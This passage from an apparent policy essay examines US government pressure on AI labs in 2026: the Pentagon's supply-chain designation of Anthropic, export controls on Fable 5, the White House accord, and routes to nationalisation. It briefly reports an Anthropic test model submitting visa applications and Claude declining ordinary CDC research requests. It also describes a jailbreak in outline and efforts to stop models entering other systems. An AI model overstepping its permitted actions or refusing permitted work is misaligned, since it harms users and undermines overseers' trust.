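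### The two uses Anthropic refused

Between December 2025 and early March 2026, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier if it preferred one.

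On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic had not accepted "all lawful uses" by then, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might use the DPA to make it provide its services without the restrictions. Judge Lin pointed out that the two threats were hard to reconcile, because the DPA would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation treated it as a danger.

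Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could deal commercially with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote that "we are very close here".

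Futurism reported that Kevin Roose, a technology journalist, worried at the time that this was an early dress rehearsal for nationalising the AI companies. By the decision-rights test, that description fits the threatened DPA order but not the exclusion, which penalised Anthropic for refusing but left it free to do so. If the penalty is severe enough, though, the practical result may be the same.

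### Two laws, two rulings

A supply-chain-risk designation lets officials keep a supplier's products out of sensitive government systems, even as part of another contractor's product. The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws at once, so the company had to sue in two courts. Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against it two to one (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

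| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, from a 2010 measure on military purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does motive matter? | Yes, the law is about sabotage and subversion | No, a supplier with good intentions can be a risk |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
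| Lack of advance notice | A breach of due process | Harmless, since Anthropic could respond later |
| Result | Designation and wider boycott blocked | Designation stands |

Both rulings can stand because the two laws are worded differently. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the D.C. Circuit distinguished Judge Lin's reasoning instead of rejecting it. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with her reading of the narrower law. But the courts disagree about why the government acted, and statutory definitions can't settle that question of fact.

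The Pentagon's main worry was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. By August the Pentagon's lawyers had largely dropped the claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models, and Judge Lin found that the remaining argument was about whether Anthropic could be trusted. The appeals court majority thought Anthropic's control over training was enough to justify the worry, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version and the military cannot keep using an old one for ever.

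Two incidents figured in the argument. In the first, Claude declined some requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) lists among the evidence that persuaded the majority. Judge Lin found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. In the second, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation abroad, reportedly the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

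Michael also declared that in a December meeting Anthropic had suggested the military could call in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. A commander could reasonably dislike this arrangement. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to the administration, argues more generally that a supplier should not become embedded in military systems and then keep a private veto over lawful operations.

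This strongly supports choosing another supplier, which Judge Lin accepted the Pentagon was free to do. It is weaker support for barring other contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work, because a company that cannot see or stop a deployed model has no veto in practice. The majority answered that the law allowed Hegseth to make a clean break without examining each contractor's use of Claude.

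Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had not meant the law to reach a contractor that was open about its restrictions, and that the next supplier would know it had to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* likewise notes that the government may now be able to use a tool associated with hostile or compromised suppliers against domestic companies whose terms of use conflict with what it wants.

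### The position in late November 2026

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports its argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. A week later 17 former national security officials who had served under both parties supported the request. They objected that Hegseth had announced his decision four days before making the formal determination, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

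The administration urged the court on 18 November to deny Anthropic's request for a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Three cases are too few to support a confident forecast.

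Until the court decides, Judge Lin's injunction blocks the wider boycott and the 2018 law keeps Claude out of Pentagon work. According to Mondaq, contractors have to remove Claude only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk. He complained that its terms prevented battlefield management and weapons development, which goes beyond the two refusals in the court record.

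### Is it the money or the threat of exclusion?

The money from the 2025 contracts gave the Pentagon little leverage. Each contract was capped at $200 million over two years, or an average of $100 million a year. That was about 2% of Anthropic's annualised revenue (monthly revenue times twelve), which passed $5 billion in August 2025, and about 1% of OpenAI's, which had reached about $10 billion in June. Both companies were growing so fast that a few weeks of growth could have replaced the contract revenue.

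Exclusion was a far bigger threat. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be 20 times the most the contract could pay in a year. Anthropic was seeking an injunction, so its estimate may be high. But more than a hundred business customers had asked Anthropic what the measures meant for them, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

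Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings between military contractors and Anthropic could also have limited the company's access to compute. Anthropic later agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing capacity from a subsidiary of SpaceX, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. SpaceX launches satellites for the US military, so the ban would have applied to it. Anthropic's ability to train its next model would then have depended on the outcome of a purchasing dispute.

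The courts stopped that ban within a month, and Anthropic has been able to bear the narrower exclusion that survived. It raised about $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, some 400 times the ceiling of its Pentagon contract. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, when the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against judicial interference in a wartime supply decision. The listing suggests that the judges were right about the scale of the harm, at least for a company that could raise that much, though a smaller lab might have given in.

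Pressure on other labs is harder to measure. Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. Yet OpenAI said in July that its Pentagon contracts prohibit mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If those limits bind the military as firmly as Anthropic's did, Anthropic's two refusals cannot fully explain its exclusion, which gives some support to Judge Lin's account of the motive. But OpenAI's contracts may give the military more room to interpret the limits, so the comparison is only suggestive.

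Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes that the government only had to win once to create risk for everyone who builds on Anthropic's models. Exclusion gives officials so much leverage partly because they can rely on several laws at once, and contractors will tend to avoid a supplier while any related case remains open.

### What an ownership stake gives the state

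In the leading American case of a government equity stake, the government gave up most of the control its shares could have provided, even though shares seem a more direct route to control than contracts. In August 2025 it agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly from grants that Intel had been due to receive anyway. Intel announced that the government would have no board seat or special right to information, and would vote with the board on matters that need shareholder approval, with limited exceptions. An ordinary investor with 10% can vote against the managers or campaign to replace them.

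The agreement also gave the government a warrant, a right to buy more shares at a fixed price. It covers a further 5% of Intel, and the government can use it only if Intel's holding in its chip-manufacturing business falls below 51%. The warrant probably affects Intel's decisions more than the government's 10% stake does, because it makes selling the business down below that level unattractive. The strongest pressure came two weeks before the deal, when Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign. As president, he could do this before the government owned any shares.

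The 5% stake that OpenAI might give the government would be worth $42.5 billion if OpenAI were valued at $850 billion, and $70 billion at $1.4 trillion. The larger sum is 350 times the ceiling of the 2025 Pentagon contract.

The votes would matter much less. To win a simple majority vote, a holder of 5% needs allies with more than 45% of the votes. At OpenAI even a majority might not decide who runs the company, because a non-profit foundation has held the right to appoint the directors since the restructuring in October 2025. Microsoft owned roughly 27% after the restructuring and could not choose the board either.

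A golden share gives the government more control than a small ordinary stake, for almost no money. The veto that kept U.S. Steel's Illinois plant open also covers moving the headquarters and shifting production abroad. In a frontier lab, a similar share could let the government block the transfer of weights or the release of a model, even if the other shareholders objected. With 5% of the ordinary shares, it could only vote against the directors who had approved the decision, and only if it had kept its voting rights.

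A large passive stake can still give the government some influence. It could threaten to sell, because a sudden sale of $70 billion in shares would probably push the price down. It could also ask for conditions when it invests. Kalash points to India, where the government might take a small stake in the AI company Sarvam because public money and computing power helped the company grow. In that case, the bargaining is over compute and happens before the government receives any shares.

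Trump's interest in public stakes has led people to ask whether AI labs might become "national champions", companies that a government supports because it wants a strong domestic producer. The Cairo Review applies the term to Intel. A formal list of AI champions would work partly through exclusion, as the Pentagon's designation did. If listed labs got better access to chips, electricity and contracts, they would have a reason to do what officials wanted so that they stayed on the list, and their rivals would have a reason to copy the terms that got them listed. The state could then influence all of them without buying many shares.

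### Shareholder, customer and regulator

Kalash warns that a government that owns part of a lab may become less willing to investigate it, enforce liability rules against it or break it up. Suppose the state holds 5% of a lab worth $1.4 trillion. If its safety officials block a release and the lab loses a tenth of its value, the state's stake falls by $7 billion. If the Pentagon excludes a rival and the lab's value rises by 1%, the stake gains $700 million, more than three times the ceiling of a 2025 contract. Even if officials ignored these effects, competitors would find it hard to believe that they had.

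A government that held a stake in an AI company would face complaints from its own treasury when officials' public remarks coincided with a fall in the company's share price. Anthropic's first days as a listed company gave a small example of such a complaint. Its shares closed at $97.17 on the first day and were trading at about $87.63 before the market opened on the second, when Michael repeated on television that the company was a security risk. There is no evidence that he caused the fall. Freedom Bunker reports that Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, still complained that the administration should coordinate its messages better, and suggested that it was perhaps not the day to appear on CNBC. The criticism concerned the share price, although Michael was speaking about military supply.

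To limit the conflict, Kalash would keep the stake passive and purchasing open to competing bids, with auditable records. The stake would not exempt the company from antitrust, liability or safety rules, nor would the state automatically rescue it if it failed. In exchange for public support, the state could ask for warrants or for a promise that the company will keep essential public services running. Such a promise would protect the state as a customer without giving it a say over anything else.

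These safeguards deal mainly with the state as a shareholder, but the Anthropic dispute arose without the state holding any shares. Michael negotiated the contract for the Pentagon and also wrote the four-page memorandum that declared Anthropic a security risk. Among his reasons, he listed the company's conduct in the talks and its statements to the press. Pentagon regulations require a risk assessment from a different official, the under secretary for intelligence, before the department makes a designation under the 2010 law. Following that rule would at least have left the security judgement to someone who was not negotiating the contract.

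## Soft nationalisation through testing, release and security rules

A government can influence a lab as its regulator, without being a customer or shareholder. It can ask what the lab is training, test the finished model, limit who may work on it or use it, and in an extreme case decide whether the lab gets any chips. American law already gives officials strong powers over exports and government secrets, but much weaker powers over a private company that wants to release software at home. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used an export rule against one lab, and two AI models disappeared from the American market as well as the foreign one.

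### Eight levers and their models

The levers below are ordered from least to most government control, but only roughly, since a clearance rule for a dozen employees would restrict a lab less than a strict licence would.

| Lever | Decision that moves to the state | Existing model | New law needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on training runs | None, though the lab can no longer keep a large run to itself | Surveys of industry under the DPA | No, as long as Congress keeps that power in force |
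| Testing before release | Which dangers to test for, and when the lab hands over the model | Certification tests of new aircraft | Yes, for compulsory tests |
| Resident inspectors | What outsiders may see inside the lab | Inspectors at nuclear power plants | Yes, unless the lab agrees |
| Licences | Whether a lab may train or release a model | Reactor licences and the approval of new medicines | Yes |
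| Security clearances | Who may work on sensitive projects | Clearances at defence contractors | Only for work outside government contracts |
| Export controls | Which foreigners may receive the technology | Arms-export licences | Not for weights that leave the country; lawyers dispute the answer for use over the internet |
| Classification of research | What researchers may publish or discuss | Secrecy of nuclear weapons designs | Yes, for most privately funded research |
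| Allocation of compute | Which labs can train large models | Rationing of metals in the Second World War | Partly, since the DPA might cover an emergency |

Reports, tests and inspections inform officials, but the information is of limited use without the power to act on it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every operating American nuclear power plant, where they can walk round the site and read its records on any day. The operator still runs the reactor, but it takes the inspectors seriously because the commission can fine it or suspend its licence. An inspector in an AI lab could watch training runs, check how the lab guards its weights and see how staff use a model in the months before customers get it. However, the inspector could only report back if the lab had no licence for the government to suspend.

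A release licence would work much like the approval of a new medicine, with a regulator judging the finished product on its test results. A training licence is harder to design because nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do before it is trained. The regulator would have to rely on the amount of compute, the abilities of earlier models and the security of the site. These rough indicators leave officials a lot of discretion, so a training licence could turn into soft nationalisation more easily than a release licence with published conditions.

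Clearance and classification rules mostly apply to work the government pays for. A contractor that wants secret work has to let the government vet its staff. The president's classification rules cover only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so a lab's own research usually falls outside them. The Atomic Energy Act makes an exception for nuclear weapons. Another law lets officials impose secrecy on a patent application, but a lab can avoid that by not applying for a patent.

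State allocation of compute would be the most far-reaching of these controls. During the Second World War, American officials divided the supply of steel, copper and aluminium among war programmes, and a factory without an allotment could not get the metal. Under a similar scheme for chips, a lab might keep its shareholders, staff and model weights but be unable to train its next model. The Defense Production Act's allocation power could authorise part of such a scheme, but a permanent rationing system would need an act of Congress.

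### The reporting order of 2023 and voluntary testing

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 put the mildest of these measures into practice. Developers training a model with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations by chips) had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of their safety tests. Owners also had to report any computing cluster able to perform 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the training threshold in 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. At a more realistic 40% of full speed, it would take 29 days. The cluster rule therefore gave officials a way to check whether a lab had failed to report a large run.

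The department's export-control bureau then began work on a regular reporting rule. According to the Cairo Review, the lasting importance of the reporting duty is the principle that large models and clusters are more than private assets, and that the state may demand to see what is going on in them. Klare (2026) recounts in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* that President Trump ended the duty by revoking the order on his first day in office in January 2025, before the bureau had finished its rule, and soon told officials to end his predecessor's other measures on advanced models. The DPA had not changed in the meantime, but the duty rested on an executive order, which any president can revoke.

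Testing had been voluntary from the start. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let a small government institute examine their models before release. The Trump administration kept the institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the spring of 2026 the Commerce Department announced on a web page that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined, but took the page down shortly afterwards. The Cairo Review reads the removal as a sign of disagreement inside the government about how to handle the subject. The centre can advise a lab to fix a problem but has no power to delay a release.

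### The executive order of June 2026

In May 2026 the White House drafted a more ambitious scheme. Some officials had publicly compared it with the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether a medicine may go on sale. According to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026), Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks lobbied against the draft the night before the planned signing, and Trump called off the ceremony. He said he did not want a "blocker" in the way of America's lead over China.

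He signed a revised version on 2 June. The text, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a procedure in several steps:

1. Agencies develop secret tests of how good AI models are at cyberattack.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building would qualify.
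4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government may choose together which partners get the model early.

The 30 days come before even a limited release, so the government could see a model well before the public. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that the May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry pushed for 14. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) puts the agencies' deadline for designing the framework at 1 August.

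The choice of the NSA suggests that the order is mainly concerned with cyber threats. The order gives no named role to CAISI, which has the most experience of testing commercial models, and the Commerce Department declined to tell Axios' *AI+ Government* why. The secret tests cover only cyber skills, so a model that helped someone make a biological weapon or escaped its developer's control would not qualify unless it was also especially good at hacking.

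The procedure is voluntary for developers. Section 3(c) rules out reading the section as authorising "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order. Senator Mark Warner welcomed it too, but Newsday reported him as saying that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". He was only partly right, because Trump's order did not restore the compulsory reporting that Biden's had introduced.

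Section 3(c) also restricts officials only when they act under that section, and leaves their powers under other laws unchanged. Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those laws.

### The restriction on Fable 5

Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, with extra safeguards for public use. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, who spent thousands of hours in total trying to break its safeguards. Within days of the launch, a researcher at Amazon found what seemed to be a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

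On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals, abroad or inside the United States, from accessing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed the letter, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. Anthropic cut off all users because it could not reliably sort them by nationality, according to Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent*. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the ban as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

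The company had little choice but to comply. Wilfully violating American export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, far more than the DPA's maximum of a year in prison or a $10,000 fine.

On 26 June, Lutnick wrote again and said he now considered Anthropic's safeguards good enough for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 without a licence. The exemption covered organisations on an attached list and the foreign employees of both those organisations and Anthropic. For a few days, a cabinet member was deciding which organisations could use a private company's model without a licence. On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls on both models after 18 days, and that Anthropic would start restoring access the next day (post reproduced in Willison, 2026).

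The two sides never agreed on how serious the jailbreak was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter contained no details and that officials had given it only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. A demonstration had identified a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and Anthropic found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Anthropic argued that no developer can make a model completely jailbreak-proof, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop all new releases.

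Officials may have known more than they disclosed. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* includes the view of an export lawyer who finds the government's case persuasive. If a jailbreak might give foreigners dangerous cyber skills, the cautious course is to stop access first and argue about the technical merits afterwards. This is a good reason to act within hours but a weaker one to keep the controls for 18 days, and it fails if a competitor's model was offering the same help all along. However, the only evidence that a competitor's model did so is Anthropic's own claim, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in defending its product.

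### Was access to the model an export?

Legally, the Commerce Department had imposed a licence requirement on one company. Its export rules let it tell a firm by confidential letter that a certain kind of transaction now needs a licence. Bloomberg published the letter to the company, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* later examined the two provisions the department cited. One concerns military intelligence users in a set of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela, but the letter covered citizens of every foreign country. The other allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

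A harder problem is that the weights never left Anthropic's control. Users send requests and get answers without seeing the weights or the code. American rules treat the "release" of technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. But the export-control bureau decided in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. On that reading, the department had no authority over foreign customers inside the United States.

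The department's best answer is probably distillation, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese labs of doing this to Claude. If users can extract a model's abilities this way, giving them access begins to look like a transfer. The essay's reply is an analogy with ordinary software. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the rules on deemed exports still exempt the running version. It is hard to see why slow, imperfect copying should count as a release for models when it does not for software.

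I don't think the analogy is decisive, because a distilled copy of a frontier model could matter far more to national security than a reconstructed spreadsheet program.

The department also has a stronger claim over Anthropic's foreign employees who handle the weights directly, since the weights are the technology itself. Its claim was weakest over ordinary customers, who felt most of the effect.

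A legal technology company filed a lawsuit on 23 June that raised some of these objections. The department lifted the controls a week later, leaving the objections unresolved. The 2018 export-control law also exempts decisions made under it from the usual court review of government agencies. Challengers must therefore argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

Anthropic objected mainly to the procedure. In the same statement, it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent, fair process that is set out in law and based on technical facts. The government did not have to publish a standard or hear the company before sending the letter. By the decision-rights test, this was much closer to soft nationalisation than a strict licensing law would be, at least for the 18 days it lasted.

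### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The administration then took a gentler step. On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the name Trump now prefers for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the companies promised internal controls, outside audits and oversight by their boards. They also agreed to work on keeping their systems from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Amazon and Microsoft were not among the six, although labs rent much of their compute from them and Amazon had set off the Fable 5 affair.

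Trump calls the accord "morally binding", but it appears to have no legal force, as El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* points out. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to make it binding, but Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI.

On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic before Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Nothing published at its launch gave it power to enforce the accord.

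The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day deadline, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. That gives it until 12 February 2027 to recommend what part the federal government should play in regulating AI, the task described in RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). The Force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on the risks to cybersecurity and infrastructure, on biological and other dual-use dangers, and on "model control and accountability". It did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

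Its leaders still wrote to the companies as a regulator would, warning that late notification and inadequate correction "will not be tolerated". Their first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael is to build a system for labs to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. This would revive part of the reporting that Trump ended in 2025, but would focus on accidents instead of training runs. One lab would also be reporting its most embarrassing incidents to Michael, with whom it has been in a bitter dispute.

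Clayton has compared the work to finance, where regulators and banks developed risk models together. But bank supervisors can also restrict a bank's dividends or remove its managers, so the comparison only holds if the Force or another body eventually gets similar powers. On 5 November the Justice Department created its own task force, which will work with Clayton. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists its targets as foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters, so it seems designed more to protect the labs than to control them.

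The companies accepted their first deadlines on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed that by 31 December they would form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce how they would monitor their models for unexpected access to other systems. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

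An auditor's independence depends heavily on who can dismiss it. Under the commitments as reported, each company hires its own auditor, and no official can reject the choice or stop a model because of a bad audit. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor describing the accord as "nonbinding", and the deadlines do not make it binding.

### Which measures bind

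| Measure | Legal force on a lab | What a lab risks by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting under the 2023 order | Binding until January 2025 | Penalties under the DPA |
| Testing with CAISI | None beyond what the lab agrees to | Goodwill |
| Early access under the June 2026 order | None | No stated penalty, but possible pressure through other laws |
| Letter on Fable 5 | Binding for 18 days, on disputed authority | Prison and heavy fines |
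| White House accord and its deadlines | None apparent | Public embarrassment and official displeasure |
| Incident reports to the Force | None announced at its first meeting | Official displeasure, with an unclear sanction |

Only two of these measures were ever binding on a lab, and neither was in force in early December 2026. The rest depend on companies wanting to stay on good terms with a government that can hurt them in other ways.

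The accord might gain some legal weight indirectly. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it could pursue a lab that advertised an external audit it had never commissioned. Ferguson's seat on the Force makes such a case more plausible. But the case would punish only the false statement, so a lab that honestly reported weak controls would not face one.

### Does voluntary access already work as a licence?

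Thierer thinks the voluntary label is misleading. Lennett quotes him complaining about a "continuing fiction" of voluntarism around the military-industrial complex and warning that open-ended orders give officials more ways to control AI. Several AI executives reportedly believe the government expects early access whatever the order says. The law firm Skadden suggested in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) that developers consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days. Another firm, Taft, wrote in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026) that participation might become an industry norm.

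This is evidence that careful companies will accept a delay. A licensing system would also require officials to have the power to refuse a licence. Under the June order, the developer needs no approval and may go ahead after 30 days, whatever the government has found.

The Fable 5 case supports this reading. American officials helped test the model's safeguards, but Anthropic did not need their consent to launch it. When the government later wanted the model withdrawn, it had to rely on a strained interpretation of export law. A licensing authority could have withheld or suspended its approval. The launch came weeks before the deadline for designing the new framework, so the case shows how the earlier voluntary testing worked and only suggests how the framework will work.

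Voluntary access also lacks the protections of an ordinary licence, which has known conditions and can be appealed in court. Under the June order, the tests are secret, agencies share results only "as appropriate", and a closing clause gives no one a legally enforceable right. Anthropic cooperated before the launch but still received the letter of 12 June.

So the claim is wrong about the law, and there is not yet enough evidence that it is true in practice. A lab still decides whether to release a model, but it knows that officials who dislike the decision may find another statute to use against it. The claim would be much stronger if a lab shelved a model because officials objected during the 30 days, or if a lab skipped the framework and soon afterwards received its own export-control letter.

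## Hard nationalisation: legal routes to ownership and what they would cost

The commerce secretary took two AI models off the market for 18 days with a single letter, but owning the company that made them would take an act of Congress. Buying Anthropic and OpenAI together would probably cost between two and five times what the United States spends on defence in a year. The state has five main routes, which differ in what it ends up holding.

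| Route | What the state gets | Authority it needs | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated purchase | Shares, from owners who agree to sell | A law that allows the purchase and provides the money | General Motors, 2009 |
| Compulsory purchase | Shares or assets, whatever the owners want | A law that covers that kind of property, with compensation | Conrail, 1976 |
| Temporary seizure | Control of operations, while the owners keep title | A wartime or emergency law | The railways, 1917 |
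| Conservatorship | The powers of the directors and shareholders | A law that sets the grounds, and a regulator to apply it | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2008 |
| State monopoly | The sole right to an activity or material | A law that reserves it | The Atomic Energy Act, 1946 |

### Why a president needs Congress

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running because steelworkers were about to strike. The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power to take property must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself. No act of Congress authorised the seizure, and Truman's role as commander-in-chief did not give him the power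 to seize factories at home.

Later courts have relied more on the separate opinion of Justice Robert Jackson. He thought a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has shown that it opposes the action. Truman was in the weakest position, because in 1947 Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize plants in labour disputes.

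A president who seized an AI lab by order would probably lack statutory authority, because Congress has let the general power to requisition property expire. The Defense Production Act (DPA) originally let the president requisition equipment, materials and facilities for national defence if the need was urgent, he had tried other ways of getting them on fair terms, and he paid for them. Truman's lawyers told the Supreme Court that this procedure was too slow for the steel crisis. The power lapsed on 30 June 1953 and Congress has not revived it, though the act still gives the president powers over orders, supplies and investment.

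### Do emergency powers fill the gap?

Declaring a national emergency does not create new powers. Under a 1976 law the president has to name the existing statutes he intends to use, and the likeliest ones fit an AI lab badly:

- **The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977** lets the president freeze property in which foreigners have an interest. He can confiscate it only if the foreign owner took part in an attack or armed hostilities against the United States. MGX of Abu Dhabi and Japan's SoftBank both hold stakes in OpenAI. A president might freeze those shares in an emergency, but he could not take the company.
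- **The Selective Service Act of 1948** comes closest. The president can place a compulsory order for goods that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces, and can take possession of the plant if the owner refuses to fill it. The act covers "articles or materials" and the plants that produce them, so applying it to software on rented servers would be a stretch.
- **The Communications Act of 1934** lets the president take control of facilities for wire communication in a war or under threat of one. Congress had telephone and telegraph companies in mind. Government lawyers could argue that a data centre also carries communications, though training a model has little to do with sending messages.

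At most, then, a president has an argument for running some of a lab's facilities during a conflict, but not for owning the lab. A seizure based on a weak argument could still do lasting damage, because model weights are easy to copy. The Supreme Court decided the steel case less than two months after the seizure, and the companies got their mills back intact. If officials held a lab's weights for two months, a court could order them to return the files but could not be sure that no copy remained.

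### Purchase, with and without consent

The government would need Congress's approval to buy a frontier lab, even if its owners agreed to sell. The Constitution bars spending from the Treasury without an appropriation, and a 1945 law bars agencies from acquiring a corporation to do government work unless Congress has specifically allowed it. The administration paid for its stake in Intel mostly with grants that Congress had already funded, but Congress has provided no comparable sum for buying a frontier lab.

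The government could not buy control of Anthropic on the stock exchange either. The company's November listing covered about 980 million shares (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation*, 2026), roughly 7% of the total at the time. The government would have to negotiate with the founders, employees and early investors who hold most of the rest. If the directors and shareholders with a majority of the votes approved a merger, the remaining shareholders would generally have to sell under company law, though dissenters could ask a court to set the price of their shares.

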